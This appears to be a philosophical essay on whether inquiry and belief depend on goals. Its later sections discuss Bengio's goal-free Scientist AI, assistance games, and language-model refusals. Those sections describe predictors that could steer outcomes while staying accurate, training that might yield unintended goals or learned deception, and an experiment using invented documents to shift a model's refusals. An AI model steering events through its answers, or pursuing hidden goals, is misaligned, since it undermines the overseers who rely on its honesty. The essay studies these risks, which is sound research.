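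Friedman admits that her view has awkward results. Suppose a diner who should be working out her share of the bill listens to the next table instead, and learns that someone there had twenty-eight guests for Thanksgiving. On Friedman's view, the diner now knows this but made an epistemic mistake in coming to know it. Friedman must therefore deny either that knowledge is always justified or that forming a justified belief is always permissible.

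### Whether the means norm is about knowledge

Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, replies that a norm does not become epistemic just because it helps people reach an epistemic goal. A cook who wants to make a gourmet dinner ought to go to the shops, but nobody thinks this involves a special gastronomic kind of "ought". People also inquire better when they aren't hungry, so if every means to knowledge fell under an epistemic norm, epistemologists would have to tell people to eat. Falbo considers Christoph Kelp's answer that people can shop without wanting to cook but can't inquire without trying to find something out, so inquiry has its own norms, as chess does. Falbo thinks the same reasoning would give baseball and Pokémon their own separate kinds of normativity.

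Domínguez, in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, compares two people who look up a film's start time on the same reliable website. Erika is out for an idle walk. Eric is an estate agent who should be checking a property for problems before his clients arrive in five minutes. They have the same evidence and form the same belief, but on Friedman's view only Erika's judgement is epistemically permissible. The two judgements are treated differently because of what each person had to do that evening, which has no bearing on when the film starts.

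In another of Domínguez's examples, Marcus is sitting on a bench when he should be at home doing his homework. He sees a man run into number 12, and when two policemen ask him where the pickpocket went, he tells them. If it was epistemically wrong for Marcus to form this belief, it is hard to see why the police may rely on it. They would want to know whether the street was well lit and whether he was sober, but not whether he had homework. Friedman could answer that Marcus does know where the man went, since on her view a person can know something she was not permitted to come to know. But then his belief is knowledge because of his eyesight and the street lighting, and his neglected homework counts only against how he spent the evening.

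### Whether inquiry and belief can have separate standards

In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Thorstad reaches a similar result without treating the means norm as purely practical. He holds that people can evaluate an inquiry separately from the belief it produces, as they already do with decisions and intentions. Someone who flips a coin to decide whether to save a drowning child, and then saves the child, has formed the right intention in a terrible way. If Sherlock Holmes stops listening to a witness to watch a strange bird, he inquires badly, but his resulting beliefs about the bird may be perfectly rational. These verdicts are in tension but don't contradict each other, because they are about different things.

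Falbo objects that the means norm can apply to beliefs as well as to inquiries, because having a certain belief may be a step towards an answer. She describes Enzo, a scientist whose colleagues openly dislike him. He can't work when he thinks that people dislike him, so by wishful thinking he comes to believe that he is the friendliest person in the laboratory, and his research goes well. If all epistemic norms serve inquiry, his belief seems acceptable, but it is plainly irrational. In the reverse case, Giada is reading under a tree when she sees a bird fly past, and she believes that one did. She wasn't trying to find anything out and will never need the information, but her belief is rational because it fits her evidence.

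Another way to remove the conflict is to change the evidence norm slightly. Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, proposes that someone with excellent evidence for something should believe it *if she takes a stance on it*. Whether she should take a stance at all is a separate matter. People have evidence for far more than they could think about at once, so a norm requiring them to believe all of it would make conflicting demands even without the window-counting case. Haziza also argues that a belief can be permissible when forming it was not. A student who takes a picture of himself during an exam may break a rule against using phones, but he does nothing wrong by having the picture afterwards. Similarly, the diner has no reason to give up her belief about the Thanksgiving guests once she has paid the bill.

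Haziza's norm fits the hut example well, since the club's goals determine whether the hiker considers the ground, and the pits determine what she should believe about it. But it doesn't resolve Enzo's case. If he can't do his research without believing that his colleagues like him, then he should believe it under the means norm, but under Haziza's norm he shouldn't believe it against his evidence. Haziza accepts for the sake of argument that both norms are epistemic, so the contradiction returns. Falbo can avoid it by saying that Enzo's belief is useful but that usefulness doesn't make a belief rational. This answer seems better, and it keeps the original division.

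### Stopping when the answer is pleasing

A person who draws only conclusions that her evidence supports can still influence what evidence she has. For example, she can keep looking while the news is bad and stop as soon as it is good.

Suppose the ground beside the hut has a 50% chance of being sound, and each pit has a 60% chance of correctly showing whether it is, independently of the other pits. The hiker hopes that the ground is sound. She stops digging as soon as more pits favour building than not, or after three pits. Otherwise she is honest, and she conditionalises on the result of every pit.

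| Result when she stops | Chance if the ground is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Her credence that it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pits for building than against | 0.744 | 0.496 | 0.60 |
| One pit for, two against | 0.192 | 0.288 | 0.40 |
| Three pits against | 0.064 | 0.216 | 0.23 |

Her rule gives her the pleasing result 62 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if she always dug three pits. If the ground is unsound, the rule raises her chance of a misleading majority from about 35 per cent to nearly 50 per cent.

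However, the rule doesn't make her overconfident. Among the occasions when she stops with a credence of 0.6, the ground is sound 60 per cent of the time. Her average credence after digging is

0.62 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.40 + 0.14 × 0.23 ≈ 0.5

which is what it was before she started. Good news comes often but moves her only a little, while bad news is rarer and moves her further. She doesn't have to correct for her rule either. Whether she digs another pit depends only on the results so far, so any given series of results favours sound ground by the same amount whatever made her stop.

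She does lose accuracy. If she recommends whatever her credence favours, she will be right 62.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent if she always digs three pits. She will also approve unsound ground much more often than she rejects sound ground.

Her credence of 0.6 is too low for knowledge, but she could dig until she was 99 per cent confident that the ground was sound. If it was unsound, she would have a chance of at most 1 in 99 of reaching that point, however long she was willing to dig. If she did reach it, her evidence would be as good as if she had stopped for any other reason.

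The club can be misled more easily. If she shows the members the result of every pit, they should reach the same credence as she did, even if they know nothing about her rule. But suppose she is willing to dig up to 101 pits, stops as soon as the pits in favour are ahead, and reports only that more pits favoured building than not. Members who know how she works should have a credence of 0.6. Members who assume she dug all 101 will have a credence of about 0.98, because a majority among so many pits would be strong evidence. On unsound ground she could truthfully make this report about two times in three. If a year later she remembers the report but not how she stopped, she will be in the same position as the members who didn't know.

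### An experiment on wishful judgement

Real people may not update their beliefs so honestly. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, asked 84 people to play a game in which televisions and telephones passed along a conveyor belt on a screen. The players had to say whether the items came from a factory that made mostly televisions or one that made mostly telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked, and gained points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones.

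Each player had also "invested" in one type of factory. Players received a bonus whenever they were in a factory of that type and paid a penalty whenever they were not, whatever they answered. They therefore had a reason to hope they were in that type of factory but no reason to say so. The researchers checked that players understood this.

Players nevertheless judged that they were in the desirable factory 53.7 per cent of the time, more often than they really were. They looked at fewer items before judging a factory desirable than before judging it undesirable, and they accepted a less one-sided mix of items as enough. They misjudged 31 per cent of undesirable factories but only 25 per cent of desirable ones.

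These errors alone don't show that anyone misjudged the evidence, because the honest hiker would make lopsided errors too. To find out more, Gesiarz and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, in which a running total of evidence moves unsteadily until it reaches one of two thresholds and the person answers. The best-fitting version had two biases. The total started slightly nearer the desirable threshold, at 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, and it moved faster when the player was in the desirable factory. The researchers interpret the faster movement as players giving more weight to evidence they liked.

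A head start towards one threshold has the same effect in the model as needing less evidence to reach it, so a player who merely stopped early for good news could show this bias. Giving welcome evidence extra weight, by contrast, means that a wish is affecting the conclusion itself. Gathering more evidence may not correct the mistake, since the player may weigh the new evidence in the same unequal way. The estimates suggested that 87 per cent of players gave welcome evidence extra weight and 62 per cent had a head start. A second study with 92 people gave the same pattern. Still, the researchers inferred these weights from answers and response times, which is less direct than asking players how confident they were after each item.

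People under threat can lean towards conclusions they don't want to be true. Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, used the same game with items that matched the factory 60 per cent of the time. Before it began, they told some players they would later have to give a speech in front of judges, which had nothing to do with the factories. The analysis covered 83 people, 40 of them in this group. The threatened players needed weaker evidence than the others to conclude that they were in the undesirable factory. According to the model, this was because negative evidence built up relatively faster. Globig and colleagues suggest that such a shift could be useful, since it is often safer to assume the worst in a dangerous place. Even so, conclusions reached this way are no better supported than those that lean towards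 what people hope is true.

People can also go wrong by choosing which source to look at. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022) found that people who had made a visual judgement then gathered more information about the option they had chosen, especially if they were confident. They tended to stick with that option even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled what the participants saw. This suggests that much of the harm came from how people searched, although an earlier choice, and not necessarily a wish, guided their search.

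### Whether the stakes affect knowledge

Some philosophers think that goals also matter to knowledge through the cost of being wrong. Suppose the hiker has dug enough pits to be 99 per cent confident that the ground is sound, and it is. The club is thinking of building a tool shed, which would be worth 1 if it stood and −10 if it sank. The expected utility of building is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89

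Since not building is worth 0, the club should go ahead. Now suppose that it wants a bunkhouse instead, and that a collapse with people asleep inside would be worth −1,000. The expected utility is then

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

and the club should not build without checking further.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009), hold that a person knows something only if it is supported well enough for her to rely on it in deciding what to do. The hiker can't rely on the ground being sound when the plan is for a bunkhouse, so on this view she doesn't know that it is. With the same evidence, she could know it if the plan were for a shed. Jason Stanley defended a similar view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). Philosophers call the idea pragmatic encroachment.

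It seems strange that she could lose knowledge because a committee changed its plans. Opponents say she knows in both cases but should dig again before anyone builds a bunkhouse, because a mistake would be so serious. If so, she should be able to say "I know the ground is sound, but we had better check", which also sounds strange.

Whichever side is right, her pits support a credence of 0.99 under both plans. The stakes affect only how much support she needs for knowledge. Wanting the bunkhouse more doesn't give her better evidence that it would stand. Domínguez thinks Friedman's view gives practical matters a much larger role than this. The practical matter in the bunkhouse case is how bad it would be to act on the belief if it is false, whereas Eric's belief about the film is at fault only because he had something more urgent to do.

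### Whether desires can break ties

Boella and colleagues suggested that goals might help an agent choose between two incompatible sets of beliefs when the evidence supports both equally well. Suppose one experienced builder tells the hiker that the ground is sound, another says it isn't, and she has no reason to trust either more. She might accept the first builder's claim because it leaves her free to pursue the hut.

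If she has credences, she doesn't need to choose, because she can give each possibility 0.5. Choosing would also distort her decision. Suppose a hut that stands has a utility of 1, and building has a disutility of 0.6 whether or not the hut stands. With a credence of 0.5, building has an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so she shouldn't build. If she comes to believe the ground is sound because she wants the hut, she calculates 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and builds. This counts her desire for the hut twice, once in the utility of 1 and again in her belief about the ground. An agent that stores only outright beliefs may have to plan on one assumption or the other, but it can do this without treating the assumption as established.

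William James defended a bolder view in *The Will to Believe* (1897). He held that when a choice between beliefs is important and unavoidable, and the evidence can't settle it, people may let their feelings decide. This is most plausible when holding a belief helps make it true, as when the hiker's confidence affected her pace. Two credences matched her chances, so she could choose between them based on her wish for water without being wrong. James's view is less plausible for her beliefs about the ground under the hut, which her confidence can't change.

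### Whether truth is a goal of belief

A common explanation of what is wrong with Enzo's belief, and with most attempts to break ties by desire, is that belief aims at truth. Bernard Williams made this idea prominent in 1970, when he argued that people can't simply decide to believe something. In Law's example, the person offered a vast sum to believe in pixies might have a good reason to *try* to believe in them, but couldn't treat the money as evidence that they exist.

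Thorstad reports two arguments that explain this difference. Nishi Shah holds that people who ask themselves whether to believe something end up asking whether it is true. Thomas Kelly holds that people can't believe something on the basis of the good consequences of believing it. Neither argument applies to inquiry, which people can undertake to satisfy their curiosity, plan for retirement or settle a bet. If Shah and Kelly are right, people can have practical reasons for choosing a question and how to investigate it, but they must base their conclusion on the evidence alone.

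But if belief aims at truth, every belief may seem to depend on the goal of believing what is true. Some philosophers accept this. Friedman notes that they explain why people should follow their evidence by saying that people are trying to know more and that following evidence is a way to do that.

Enzo's case is a problem for this explanation. Falbo supposes that Enzo does want true beliefs in general. His false belief about his colleagues serves that goal because it lets him make many discoveries, but it is still irrational. A person with an ordinary goal can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, but the fact that a belief will lead to other true beliefs is not evidence that it is true.

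People can also have reason to believe things that they would rather not find out. The reader who enjoys crime novels for the suspense doesn't want to know who the villain is. If a reliable friend tells her, she has excellent reason to believe it, although believing it frustrates the only goal she has in the matter. Kelly used a similar example, about the ending of a film, to argue against the view that reasons for belief depend on a person's goals. A defender of that view could reply that a policy of following the evidence serves people well overall. That may explain why people adopt the policy, but not why the reader's belief is still well supported when she would be better off without it.

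The aim of belief therefore looks more like a standard than a goal. A state has to meet this standard because it is a belief, and a false belief is mistaken whether or not anyone wanted to avoid it. Velleman suggested that the aim may also involve the processes that form and revise a person's beliefs, which may work towards truth without her intending it. The hiker's beliefs about the ground would then depend on an aim, but not on anything she wants. She would still come to believe that there was clay in the pit in front of her if she had stopped caring about the hut.

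## Whether a system can have beliefs without goals of its own

Someone who has stopped caring about a hut can still have beliefs about the ground beside it, but she has cared about other things all her life. If beliefs require prior goals, a system that has never had goals should have no beliefs, or only poor ones. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build such a system, which he calls the Scientist AI, mainly for safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that nobody yet knows how to give a very capable artificial agent goals that reliably avoid harm. They propose building a system that explains the world without pursuing any goals.

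Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares a system that has beliefs but no goals of its own to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict what will happen but contain no preference for any outcome. He also likens such a system to a theoretical scientist, who tries to explain the data she already has, rather than an experimental scientist, who plans how to get more.

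### How the Scientist AI would work

The central part is a predictor. Given a statement *y* and some context *x*, it produces a number Q(*y* | *x*), its probability that *y* is true. Training pushes this number towards

P(*y* | *x*, *D*)

where P is a prior and *D* is a fixed set of data. The predictor therefore approximates the credence that an ideal reasoner would reach by conditionalising on the data and the context.

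Most of the available data is text, and people write for a purpose. A system that learns to imitate them may pick up their purposes too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a step called contextualisation. Before training, software marks each item either as an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something a particular source said at a particular time. For example, "I will do anything to avoid being switched off" becomes a record that a certain author wrote those words. The record is true whatever the author's motives were, and the predictor has to explain it. A statement of a goal is then evidence about its author, not something for the predictor to imitate. When somebody makes a factual claim, the explanations the predictor considers must include the possibility that the claim is true.

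The other main requirement is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose designers let hikers use several versions for a season and kept the one that most accurately forecast whether they would find water. The designers might end up with a version whose gloomy forecasts made hikers give up, since hikers who give up predictably find nothing. The 2026 design prevents this by fixing the data before training starts. What happens after people use the predictor can only become data for a later training run.

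Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves one step left or right along a number line. If the predictor gives a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could remain accurate while steering the point towards 5 by giving 3/4 whenever the point was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

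Their formal condition excludes this predictor. Left and right are mirror images under the prior, so a predictor that favours right at −2 must favour left equally at 2, whereas the one steering towards 5 favours right at both. But a predictor that steered the point towards 0 would meet the condition, because 0 is its own mirror image. The ideal posterior always meets the condition, but a half-trained predictor may not, so Bengio and colleagues require only that training treat a predictor and its mirror image alike.

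### What the 2026 argument proves

Training never matches the posterior exactly, and along the way it might produce a predictor whose errors happen to serve some goal. The design includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. The theorem in their June 2026 paper is that, at every stage of training,

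probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *C* and *R*, they sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far each is from the posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's settings are random. *C* is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. The proof is short:

1. The probability of a dangerous predictor is the average of the dangerous shares of the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band.
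2. Each of these shares is at most *C* times what it was before training.
3. Each share before training was at most *R*.
4. So every share is at most *C* × *R*, and their average is too.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million. But Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and if *R* times *C* were greater than 1, the theorem would place no useful limit on the probability.

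Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 risky replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if a single fault, such as underrating harms that build up slowly, caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be about one in 100. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors might not be rare if harmful errors lined up with changes that the training objective hardly penalises.

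They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training points towards the dangerous predictors. That is a good reason to think training won't specifically select for them, but training could still favour them by accident. The paper suggests looking for dangerous predictors within a band, which could show that *R* is large but not prove that it is small.

The argument also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole series of answers. It doesn't cover misuse, or harm from honest mistakes due to missing data. The paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and it reports no trained system. At most, it shows that building a predictor without goals is a coherent aim and identifies what would have to be true for training to produce one safely.

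### Choosing experiments and learning causes

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the best way to do science is usually to seek out information, so a system that can't explore will fall behind those that can. It adds that nobody can work out what causes what by observation alone without already making some causal assumptions.

Suppose half the walkers on the mountain drink from the spring. Of those who drink, 30 per cent fall ill, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The water may be making people ill, or it may be harmless and people who already feel unwell may be more likely to drink. Both explanations fit the records. If everyone drank, 30 per cent would fall ill on the first explanation and 20 per cent on the second. A predictor that starts with a credence of 0.5 in each explanation will predict 25 per cent, and more records like these will never change its prediction.

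The hiker's club could settle the matter by tossing a coin to decide who drinks. The Scientist AI would not propose this on its own. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that when two theories fit the data equally well, the system "rests in that ambiguity" and averages across them.

A commenter replies that causal assumptions can be easy to find, since causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they talk about causes. The objector answers that a system relying on this would only be indexing what people have already written. But the data can also include other people's experimental results. If another club has already tossed the coin, the predictor can learn from its records whether the water is harmful, just as a doctor can learn from a trial she didn't run. A system that never acts can therefore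 learn about causes, but it often depends on someone else having acted, usually to learn or achieve something.

The 2025 paper argues that people can turn probabilistic predictions into designs for experiments. The predictor could estimate how likely each result of the coin-tossing trial is and what the credences should be afterwards. The club could then work out the value of the information. Somebody other than the predictor has to decide whether the trial's question matters more than one about the moss on the hut.

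The 2026 paper allows for a separate component that learns which databases to search or which programs to run. A search counts as successful if it makes the predictions more accurate. This component has something like the curious hiker's goal, so Bengio and colleagues have kept the goal out of the predictor but not out of the whole system.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Forecasts can affect their own accuracy, as the hiker's confidence about reaching the spring affected her pace. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. The predictor then couldn't steer events through its answers, but those answers wouldn't address the hiker's actual situation, because she will hear the forecast and react to it.

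The 2026 design instead asks how likely *y* would be if the system gave the answer *q*, for different values of *q*. The answer it releases should satisfy

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*))

where "do" means treating the answer as an intervention, not as evidence about what led to it. For the hiker, both 0.2 and 0.9 satisfy this, and the predictor has no reason to favour either. The surrounding software has to choose, using a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm.

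Fornasiere and colleagues mention another possible rule, which ignores consequences and picks the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the answer closer to 0.5, the hiker will hear 0.2 and have one chance in five of reaching water, although 0.9 would have been just as honest. The rule's answer still affects whether she reaches water, and she would have good reason to prefer a rule that took account of what she wanted.

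### Whether the user supplies the missing goal

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter says that a system is an agent if people plan to act on its advice. Another points out that a program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once someone calls its outputs "moves".

The most useful reply in the discussion is that an agent's outputs are selected to bring about an outcome, so they depend on how people will respond, while a predictor's are selected for being true. Suppose the hiker always takes the branch she is advised not to take. An agent that wanted her to reach the spring, and thought it was probably on the left, would tell her to go right. A predictor asked where the spring is would still give a probability of 0.6 that it is on the left. The chess program is different because a move's "quality" means how much it helps a player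 win, so the question already contains a goal.

The hiker and the predictor together can still pursue water. The 2025 paper accepts that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened next. Another participant in the discussion worries that this could happen by accident whenever the outputs have a regular effect on the world. Even so, the goal of finding water is the hiker's. If she stopped wanting water, the pair would stop pursuing it, but the predictor would still give the same answers.

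This supports a weaker version of the view that acquiring beliefs starts with goals. People with goals have to choose the data and the questions, but the system that acquires the beliefs need not have goals of its own. Some philosophers define belief partly by how it combines with desire to produce action. They could object that only the hiker has beliefs, some of which she gets by consulting the predictor as an instrument. But if a belief is a state that represents the world and ought to change with the evidence, there is a good case that the predictor has beliefs too.

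### Whether the training objective is a goal

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained in the ordinary way, to give high probability to what actually happened, isn't directed at a goal, even though training makes it more accurate. They think it has a preference if its designers artificially give one answer double weight.

Suppose that in 60 per cent of cases like the hiker's, the spring is on the left. Ordinary training looks for the probability *q* that minimises

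−[0.6 × ln *q* + 0.4 × ln(1 − *q*)]

which is 0.6. If the designers count every case with the spring on the left twice, the 0.6 in the formula becomes 1.2, and the best *q* rises to 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. If they give double weight to the whole question, compared with other questions, both terms double and the best *q* is still 0.6. A designer's goals can therefore affect which questions a predictor answers well without biasing the answers, just as the club's plans led the hiker to examine the ground without telling her what she would find.

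But "preference" is a strong word for what the biased classifier has. Its credence that the spring is on the left is 0.75 when the evidence supports 0.6, which is a fault in a belief. It does nothing to make the spring be on the left. To have a goal, it would have to select its outputs based on their effects.

The ordinary training objective determines which settings a predictor ends up with, but the trained predictor need not check whether an answer will reduce its error. In this respect, accuracy is more like a standard a belief has to meet than something a believer wants.

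Training could still produce a goal that nobody intended. A participant in the online discussion thinks this is more likely when training rewards outcomes in the world, especially over long periods. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly be an agent, whereas one trained on single answers to fixed questions probably wouldn't be. A critic replies that a system that predicts people has to learn how they achieve their goals, including by deception, and might come to apply what it learned to itself. We can't rule that out by looking at the training objective. The critic accepts that the kind of training matters, but thinks the line between agents and predictors is less sharp than the 2025 paper suggests.

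### A machine that has to find out what it is aiming at

Computer scientists have also proposed the opposite design, in which the machine has a goal but doesn't know exactly what the goal requires. Stuart Russell is its best-known advocate. In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on what they do and on what the person wants. The person knows what she wants, but the machine has only credences about it. If the machine has to act at once, it maximises expected utility, treating the things she might want as the possible states.

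Suppose a robot is guiding the hiker. It knows that the spring is on the left and the viewpoint is on the right, but its credence is 0.6 that she wants water and 0.4 that she wants the view. Taking her where she wants to go has a utility of 1, so leading her left straight away has an expected utility of 0.6. Asking her first raises that to 1, so asking is worth 0.4. The spring map was worth the same amount to the thirsty hiker, who knew what she wanted but not where it was. Unlike the Scientist AI, the robot has its own reason to resolve its uncertainty.

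It can also learn from what she does. Say it starts to go left and she pulls it back, which it thinks she would do nine times in ten if she wanted the view and one time in ten if she wanted water. Its credence that she wants water should fall to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

and it should turn right. A robot built simply to reach water would have no such reason to turn round.

The robot's belief about what she wants changes with the evidence, but its aim of giving her what she wants stays the same. What it does depends on both, as a Humean would expect. It goes left because it believes that she wants water, but a robot built to thwart her could have the same belief and would go right because of it. Someone who thinks that desires are beliefs might say that the first robot's desire to go left just is its belief that she wants water, but the second robot would have that belief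 without that desire.

The designers also have to supply assumptions about how her behaviour relates to her wishes. If the robot assumed that she usually pulled back from what she wanted, with the same two chances reversed, the same tug would raise its credence that she wants water to about 0.93. And if it began with a credence of 1 that she wanted water, no tug would change that credence. The robot can find out what she wants only if its designers leave it uncertain at the start and give it roughly correct assumptions about what her behaviour indicates.

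### Language models

A language model also begins as a predictor. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and at this stage it adapts to the text much as a belief should adapt to the world. This is less clear once it starts to write, because each word it produces becomes part of the text it has to continue. To make a chat model, developers then train it to write as an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. After this, the model may refuse to explain how to pick a lock.

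One could say that the model wants the assistant not to discuss picking locks. One could describe the refusal equally well by saying that the model has a very strong prior that the assistant never discusses this, and that it writes what it expects the assistant to write. On the second description, the refusal is a prediction that the model makes true, as goals are in active inference.

The descriptions imply different results when the evidence changes. Suppose researchers trained the model on invented manuals and news reports saying that this assistant now explains how to pick locks, without rewarding any answer. In separate conversations, they could then ask the model to predict how the assistant would respond to a question about locks, and ask it such a question directly. If the model had been refusing only because it expected the assistant to refuse, its prediction and its own answer should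 change together. If it predicted an explanation but still refused, something other than that expectation would be causing the refusals, and that cause would be functioning more like a desire.

Researchers could also do the reverse, rewarding explanations until the refusals stopped and then checking whether the forecast had changed. If the refusals and the forecast could each change without the other, it would be useful to credit the model with two kinds of state. If they always changed together, the result would be harder to interpret, since training might have altered two separate states at once. The forecast is also itself text that training has shaped, so it may not reveal the expectation, if any, that guides the model's answers.
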